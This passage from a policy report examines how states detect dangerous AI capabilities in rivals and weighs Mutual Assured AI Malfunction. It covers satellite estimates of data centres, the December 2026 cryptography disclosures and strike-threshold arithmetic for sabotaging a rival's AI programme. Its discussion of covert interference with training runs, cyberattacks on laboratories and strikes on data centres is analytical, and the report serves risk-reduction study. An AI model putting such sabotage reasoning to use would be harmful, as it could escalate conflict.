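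That exchange took far longer than seven minutes. There is no public record of any leader using the hotline to check one of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995. A leader who suspects an attack may also distrust a denial, because a real attacker would deny it. The hotline is therefore more useful in a crisis lasting hours or days, when each side can explain movements that would otherwise frighten the other.

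### What remains in late 2026

Washington and Moscow have kept their agreements on notices and communication better than their limits on weapons. Before New START ended, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow remained committed to giving notice of missile launches and major strategic exercises, Interfax reported. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a commentary on an appeal that 41 countries made in August, confirms that the two countries still carry out their 1988 agreement on launch notices.

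New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and gave each regular data about the other's forces. It became less informative in the years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year. Russia says it will respect the limits as long as the United States does.

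New START's inspections and data made worst-case guesses less likely in the years between crises, but the treaty never gave a president extra minutes to judge a warning. Most of the experts quoted in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) valued this predictability more than the limits themselves. On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021 (Associated Press, 2026).

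The United States and China have far fewer of these measures. They have never had a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, a launch-notification agreement, a pair of risk reduction centres or an equivalent of the 1971 accidents agreement. China was never part of Open Skies. The two countries have a leaders' hotline, agreed in the late 1990s, and a defence line dating from 2008, but Beijing has not always answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

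The most obvious gap is advance notice of missile launches. China agreed to exchange such notices with Russia in 2009, so it does not object to them in principle. On 6 July 2026 China fired what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile towards the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. In a statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 41 countries then complained that recent tests in the Pacific had come without enough notice or detail, and asked for 24 hours' notice of the missile type, launch area and planned time.

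Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) urged Washington and Beijing to start talks on a notification agreement when the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and contained no steps for managing the risks, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

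China may soon need such agreements more than it used to. It long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not launch on warning. The Pentagon now reports that China is building early-warning satellites and preparing some of its missiles for quick launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new.

In the table, p is the chance that a threat is real, C is the loss from striking, L is the loss from a threat that isn't stopped, and w is the chance that a later warning would come in time.

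| Measure | What it changed | Evidence of effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers that turn back without a further order | Lower C for a first response | Crews could take off or start engines on a false alarm without starting a war; several armed bombers crashed | US bombers off alert since 1991 |
| Missile submarines | Lower L | Strong, because an attacker cannot expect to destroy them all | In service |
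| Hardened silos | Lower L at first | Good until missiles became accurate, then a reason to launch early | In service, with US missiles on alert |
| Satellites and radars that must agree | Higher w, better estimate of p | Helped officers dismiss the 1979 and 1980 alarms | In service; weaker in Russia |
| Joint early-warning centre, 2000 | Higher w for both sides | A temporary centre worked in 1999–2000 | Never opened |
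| INF Treaty, 1987 | Longer flight times, so higher w | Removed Pershing II but left submarine missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Lower p after an odd event | Little public evidence | In force |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Faster checking, so higher w | More than 25,000 New START messages | Open, with less to report |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Lower p during a test | Good compliance; a lost Norwegian notice caused the 1995 alarm | In force between the US and Russia; no US–China agreement |
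| Exercise notices, 1986 | Earlier warning of an invasion | Worked in the late 1980s; did not stop Russia in 2022 | Successor rules survive, largely without Russia |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Better estimate of p over weeks | More than 1,500 flights | Continues without the US or Russia |
| Hotline, 1963 | Higher w in longer crises | Helped in 1967; no known use in a false alarm | Working; China does not always answer its US line |
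| New START, 2010 | Better estimate of p over years | Regular inspections until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Taking silo missiles off alert | No option to launch within minutes | Untested for missiles that a state means to keep | US government opposed |
| Decide under attack | Lower C for a mistaken order, higher w | Untested | Proposal only |

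## How early and how reliably can a rival detect dangerous AI capabilities?

A satellite can detect a missile's hot exhaust within a minute of launch, but no comparable signal marks the moment when an AI system becomes dangerous. Foreign governments can watch the chips, power supplies and buildings that AI research needs, often more than a year before a laboratory uses them. They can learn what the models can do only if the developer publishes it or a spy finds out. Rivals therefore have only weak evidence of danger at first and tend to get strong evidence late.

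### What satellites and sales records show

AI chips give off so much heat that the data centres housing them need rows of cooling towers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling at the chipmaker Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate its computing power. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, published the estimate.

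Cottier and Bye bought commercial satellite images and examined the cooling units. The type, size and number of units determine how much heat they can remove, and so roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of up to 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye left out another zone of almost identical buildings because it has few cooling towers. Smaller details showed which buildings were working. In one image, water vapour seemed to hang over a cooling tower, and in another the fans had the coloured "ghosts" that appear when blades are turning.

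No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye therefore worked out the likely mix from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that its chips go into use about four months after they are sold. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have about the same AI computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

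That estimate is precise enough for some questions. Its central value is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of its range is about 12 per cent. An American official could therefore safely conclude that Horinger has far less capacity than Colossus 2.

The range is too wide to track growth from one year to the next. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the building work, the central projection for early 2028 is also 141,000. An analyst therefore can't quite rule out that Huawei already has the capacity Epoch AI expects it to have more than a year from now.

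Construction gives a rival long notice. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. It is harder to tell from occasional images when a building starts running. One building was not yet at full capacity on 5 March 2026 and was running by 12 May, which leaves a gap of almost ten weeks. A government with its own satellites could take images more often.

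Chip supply can be forecast even further ahead, because factories take years to build. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

None of these measurements shows what the chips are doing. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger to both train and run large models, and the campus probably has many kinds of customer. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and help train a new model the next. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington cannot know how China uses its chips without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

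### What outsiders cannot see

A better training method may exist only in a few files and in the heads of the people who devised it, and a company can keep its strongest model private. Only the company can measure how much of its research AI systems are doing. A worried rival would want that figure most, because automated AI research is the most likely route to a sudden lead.

Even with that figure, a rival would struggle to tell when AI becomes dangerous. In an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI's contribution to research grows gradually. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its makers intended it. The essay describes a very short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses, such as writing software,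 and a decisive military advantage. Iran's uranium posed a similar problem, since material enriched to 60 per cent was already most of the way to bomb grade.

| Sign | How an outsider could learn of it | How early it appears | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Factory output, sales, memory imports | Years ahead | Who gets the chips |
| New data centres | Satellite images | 20 months ahead at Horinger | What the owner will use them for |
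| Working data centres | Vapour, moving fans, parked cars | Weeks or months after opening | Whether they train new models or serve customers |
| Published models | Testing them | After the developer has finished | What the developer is holding back |
| Algorithms and unreleased models | Leaks, spies, hacking | Depends on luck | Whether the information is true and current |
| Share of research done by AI | Company records | Depends on luck | How much faster progress will become |

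An early sign of a dangerous AI project may be weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running such a project. The project would certainly need a huge data centre, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival without such a project would build the data centre anyway. Seeing the data centre would therefore raise the officials' estimate only to 12 per cent. If spies then obtained test results of a kind they would find in 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones, the estimate would rise to 68 per cent.

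With the costs used earlier, a government with no hope of later warning strikes when its estimate reaches 30 per cent. The data centre alone would leave the estimate well below that, and the spies' report would raise it well above. In reality the United States and China would build large data centres in any case, so the early sign is probably worth even less than in this example.

### Arnold's four problems

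*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, criticises a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. This works only if each state can tell when a rival is getting close. Arnold thinks states may fail to do so because the signs they watch are poor proxies for progress, progress may be too fast, and the work is spread over too many places, and that spying may provoke a conflict.

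The usual proxies for AI capabilities are chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. A government that counts only hardware might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that needs few chips.

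Arnold's example of a missed warning is DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with far less money and hardware than American companies were using for their best models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

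Officials' surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew, because the agencies may have written reports that nobody senior read. DeepSeek had released a public preview of R1 two months earlier, but the warning did not reach the people who would have had to act on it. R1 brought China closer to the American laboratories without putting it ahead, and DeepSeek ended the uncertainty by publishing the model. A laboratory seeking a decisive lead would have good reason to keep such a model secret.

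Speed makes every other problem worse, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what was happening. Arnold thinks this could set off a spiral of fear like the one Schelling described.

Spying is harder when AI development is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries such as France. He thinks China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American laboratories have had lax security, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that watches its own people closely. But many Chinese companies publish their models, so the United States, like anyone else, can test them.

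If Arnold is right, China gets earlier and better warning than the United States does. By the logic of Schelling's padlock, that makes Americans safer too, because China is less likely to strike on weak evidence. But a hacker who can read a laboratory's test results may also be able to copy its models, so the access that reassures China could also shrink the American lead.

The same overlap makes spying provocative. A state that discovers an intruder in its laboratory cannot tell whether the intruder came to measure its progress or to steal its work. Arnold expects both sides to respond with more secrecy and perhaps false information that understates their progress. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but he doubts rivals would do so if they believed the winner would dominate the world.

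Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would raise the risk of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think that rivals can see a good deal, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and weak security leaves most laboratories open to capable states. The first point is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't improve the warnings rivals would get. The second holds only while security stays weak, and a laboratory that expected sabotage would want to improve its security.

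### Capability tests and safety margins

A rival that stole a laboratory's own test results might still misjudge the laboratory's AI capabilities. According to MIRI's essay, developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be even at one narrow task, such as finding flaws in software. A model can also improve considerably after its tests if developers train it further or connect it to tools that let it work through long tasks alone. A low score therefore sets a minimum for what the model can do, and gives a foreign government little assurance about what the same model will do six months later.

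Laboratories have tried to allow for this by testing early and often. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, required new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. If it grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes just over seven months. If automated research made it grow tenfold in six months, the same increase would take less than four months. Laboratories have since revised their frameworks, but any margin measured in computing power gives less time as progress speeds up, which is when warning matters most.

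A margin of this kind warns the laboratory, and others learn of it only if the laboratory tells them, which sometimes happens. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Both warnings concerned abilities that companies planned to sell or expected criminals to use. A company working on a secret military project would have no commercial reason to publish such a warning.

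### Days, months or years

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, believes that automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days to weeks of starting, too little time for a rival to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which they say would leave "plenty of time" to disrupt the research.

The second sentence does not follow from the first, as the subtraction in the first section shows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival's intelligence services need five months to detect the run and three to check, and that its government needs two to decide and act.

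| Length of the run | Time needed to respond | Effective warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | −4 months |
| 2 weeks | 10 months | about −9½ months |

The break-even point is a run of ten months, which falls within Hendrycks and Khoja's range. A run of "months" may be far too short for a response, while a run of "years" would leave time to spare. A government that watched the right laboratory constantly and planned its response beforehand might detect, check, decide and act in three months, which would leave three months in a six-month run. Even this response would be too slow for a two-week run. If the laboratory's preparations became visible four months before a six-month run, a ten-month response would arrive just in time.

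The dispute is partly about when detection comes too late. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that this depends on the gap between the two sides, not on a single threshold. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its independence even if the United States reaches superintelligence a week earlier. Very fast progress could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. If progress falls between these extremes and takes months to years, Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time.

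He also gives reasons why it might not. A large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump, though progress so far has been fairly steady. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods can lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence services might then collect accurate reports of American progress and Chinese leaders might dismiss them, much as American analysts explained away the photographs of China's test tower in 1964.

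Forecasts made in late 2026 leave less time than Hendrycks and Khoja assumed. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research and perhaps creating a runaway loop. Arnold had cited forecasts with the same earliest date in August 2025, so the time left before it has shrunk by 15 months. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, getting there from the models of December 2026 would take less than 13 months, close to the 12-month case in the table. But 2027 is the early end of what these experts expect, and we can't infer from an arrival date how long the last and fastest stretch of progress would take.

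### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how such a warning can reach governments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along.

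The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government but gave no date. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report that talks began in the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

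If those talks covered the same discoveries, the government knew of them three to six months before the public. Nobody could have learned of them by measuring data centres. The only public sign had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how an Anthropic model had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. A foreign intelligence service could have inferred that American models were becoming good at breaking codes, but not that they had found a flaw in codes people rely on.

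On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight companies backed the guidance that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which does not mention the discoveries. Some people outside government already knew more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that "we were briefed on something".

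Outsiders could not tell at first which discovery the NSA meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research that lowered confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though it posed no practical threat to them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's notice to that research, while Matishak and Martin thought the connection unclear. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the NSA's discovery was new and valid, was separate from Anthropic's research, and concerned different algorithms that are now in use. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

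A government without such channels could not have checked, because the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Those details matter because some attacks are much easier to check than others. A post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code and checking whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to confirm. Even if a computer can check the proof, human experts may have to decide whether it proves the right claim.

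The NSA's notice also warned Beijing and Moscow about American capabilities. They learned that American companies had found a real weakness and that the NSA knew the details, so they have to consider that American agencies may be able to read some of their messages, now or soon. The notice also gave their own researchers a reason to look for the weakness. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a laboratory a few months behind could find them too. Stealing the work might be quicker, and Constantin reports that American intelligence officials fear China could do this and use the work to break encryption.

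Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and the British agency agreed. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them and described the threat as "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for the public, but less so for a government whose enemies have a state's computing power and patience.

The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. That gives them at most seven months. Britain has kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. If a hostile state needed two years from December 2026 to find and exploit the same weakness, the companies would finish 17 months early, while British systems that took until the deadline would be about two years late.

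For some information, the warning is already too late. The NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they can. Changing the encryption in 2027 will protect messages sent after that, but not the copies a rival has already stored.

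## Would a state sabotage a rival's AI programme on uncertain evidence?

A government that doubts its evidence is unlikely to bomb a rival's data centres, but it might secretly damage the rival's AI programme. Secret sabotage costs less than open war, and the victim may never find out who did it. Governments could therefore be tempted to use it while the signs of a dangerous project are still weak.

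MAIM, the proposal that Arnold criticised, is meant to turn that temptation into deterrence. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. A rival that alone had superintelligence could invent and build new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might be able to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.

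Promises would not remove this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is the commitment problem Fearon described.

The argument also requires that sabotage be possible. The huge data centres and weak security that let rivals watch a project also leave it open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply chains for AI chips for months or years. A laboratory could protect itself, but it would have to divert money and effort from its research. Attacks range from secret interference with a model's training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical destruction.

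If a rival's sabotage is likely to ruin a project before it is finished, a state has little to gain by starting the project, so each superpower would hold back from a bid for dominance.

To reduce the risk that states attack on rumours, the MAIM proposal includes several stabilising measures. Governments would agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe, so that a state could show alarm without starting a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. Inspections and other transparency measures would reduce the need to guess what rivals were doing. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion".

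The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear states can each destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it would act before its rival had harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but it is prevention as this report uses the term.

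### How cheap sabotage lowers the threshold

In the strike-threshold model, sabotage differs from bombing mainly in the cost of acting, C. With the earlier figures of L = 100 and w = 0.5, a strike with C = 30 has a threshold of 0.46. If C is 10 for secret sabotage, the threshold falls to 10 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 0.18. More than four in five projects sabotaged at that level of suspicion would be harmless.

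A threat of sabotage is more believable from a government willing to act on modest evidence. But the threat deters a rival only if holding back protects that rival from sabotage. If the government sabotages harmless and dangerous projects alike, the rival gains little from restraint.

If officials in the earlier example of the data centre and the spies' report start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the rival's project is dangerous, seeing the data centre raises it to 22 per cent, because every dangerous project needs one and 40 per cent of harmless projects also build one. Alarming test results then raise it to 82 per cent, because spies would find them in 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A government with a threshold of 18 per cent acts when it sees the data centre, while one with a threshold of 46 per cent waits for the spies' report.

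| | Cheap sabotage (threshold 0.18) | Costlier strike (threshold 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attacking a dangerous project | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of attacking a harmless rival | 40% | 2% |
| How much a rival lowers its risk by holding back | 60 points | 78 points |

The threat that is easier to carry out is also easier to believe, but here it gives the rival less reason to hold back. Carrying it out is also twenty times as likely to hit a rival that did nothing wrong. A state could promise to wait for better evidence to avoid this, but Schelling thought no inspector could check that kind of promise.

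### Whether sabotage would work

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think the threat of sabotage is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

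David Abecassis, whose essay MIRI published, expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a state that expected to dominate the world or be dominated. To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

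Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state refuses to be deterred. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delaying its programme can also give other governments much more warning time. In the earlier example, a government that needed ten months to respond to a six-month run of automated research was four months too late. If sabotage delayed the run by six months, the government would have two months to spare. Whether this helps depends on how the government uses the extra time.

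A state also has less reason to attempt sabotage that may fail. If an attack has few downsides for the attacker but works only half the time, the probability of a threat needed to justify it rises from 0.18 to 0.33. If it works one time in ten, the required probability reaches 1, and sabotage is not worthwhile even when the threat is certain.

### What sabotage might provoke

The danger to the saboteur also depends on how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

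If secret sabotage brings a loss of 10 when all goes well but has a one in ten chance of starting a war that brings a loss of 300, C is 40 rather than 10, and the threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.57. If the chance of war is three in ten, C is 100 and the threshold reaches 1.

Analysts in Washington now discuss such attacks in public. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect competition between the United States and China. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, Stokes recommended exercises that would explore at what point, and by what means, Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project. At an event in September, he said American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify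 extreme measures. The options he discussed ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to strikes on data centres, and he admitted that they could lead to full-scale war.

William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it reckless to attack data centres just because they might be used for AGI. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit American bases, data centres and targets on the US mainland. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he said he wanted to deter an attack. But the exchange suggests that C would be very high for an open strike on a nuclear power.

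Wildeford and Delaney also argue that most governments see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. The norm against attacking data centres has already weakened in one respect. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But Iran was already at war, and none of the three countries has nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centres in peacetime.

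Mazarr and his colleagues object that the threat isn't credible, and also that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". These objections seem to conflict, because a threat that nobody would carry out should not make anyone nervous, but both can be right if they apply to different kinds of attack. The consequences of an open strike are so serious that a government would probably hold back even on good evidence, but it might attempt secret sabotage on bad evidence because the consequences are much milder.

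### Unclear lines and unknown attackers

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and conclude that MAIM lacks most of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, detectable in time to respond and easy to trace, and the victim can be confident that it could retaliate. An AI programme, by contrast, can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Mazarr and his colleagues also see no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war.

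Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a trigger, and propose automated AI research instead. Abecassis thinks that may come too late. He would set the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This trigger would also cover much harmless work, and he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

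Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

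These examples support the claim that an ambiguous line can make a rival cautious, which is narrower than the conclusion Hendrycks and Khoja draw. In both, the response is uncertain, but everyone can see the power cut or the jet. With automated AI research, a government may not know whether the act has happened, and an ambiguous line does not help it decide whether its rival has crossed it.

They similarly argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, the ability to identify an attacker, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they also want early, mild attacks to warn the developer that it has crossed a line. An unexplained failure in a training run gives no such warning, because the developer might blame a software fault or the wrong country. Delaney notes, for example, that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects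 because it cannot compete in AI any other way. An attacker therefore has to choose between hiding its role, which keeps C low, and revealing it, which makes the warning clear.

### Whether MAIM or the race creates the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these objections as they answer Arnold, by arguing that the danger comes from the race itself. They think a country such as Russia might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

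The argument is right about part of the model. The race itself makes the potential loss (L) large, because the loser may lose everything, and the warning time (w) short, because progress is fast and hard to see. But preparing sabotage and persuading other governments to accept it would lower C by making sabotage easier and reducing the backlash. This policy would add a risk of its own unless something else lengthened the warning time.

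If transparency through inspections raised w from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold for low-cost sabotage would rise from 0.18 to 0.53, above the 0.46 threshold for the higher-cost strike without inspections. The full proposal could therefore be more stable than a race without it, but sabotage without transparency would be much less stable.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it cannot see without those inspections. It would have to threaten other targets to get inspections, which he calls unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think fear of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept mutual inspections. This may well be true of two states that can already see much of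 each other's work, but Abecassis's objection is strong if they cannot see it.

Analysts also disagree about how far laboratories should protect themselves. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on forces that could survive an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and defend their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

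The argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable is that a government that can still sabotage one next month has less need to do so now. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that projects may become resistant to covert sabotage. States could then threaten only open force, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

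The figures below, again invented, show why the move from vulnerable to protected projects could be the worst time.

| Situation | Cost of acting (C) | Chance of acting in time later (w) | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable project, with inspections | 10 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Vulnerable project, without inspections | 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Project about to become well protected | 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
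| Well-protected project that only open force can stop | 60 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

A rival has the strongest reason to sabotage a laboratory on weak evidence when the laboratory has just begun to protect itself, because it is still easy to sabotage but will soon be much harder to reach. Adding protection before anyone fears the laboratory's work would avoid much of this danger.

### Whether China would expect to lose

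All of this assumes that leaders believe a rival's superintelligence would ruin them. Delaney considers whether China would sabotage the United States' AI programme if the United States were ahead. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American progress by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

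Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM would work as predicted. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that the sabotage would happen and the United States would carry on regardless. These are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how MAIM can fail after the attacks have begun.

Delaney gives reasons for and against expecting China to sabotage an American AI programme. China would doubt any American promise, since the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments it saw as a challenge. The United States might program its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but would probably be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. But China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, though a shortage of computing power could still leave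 it behind.

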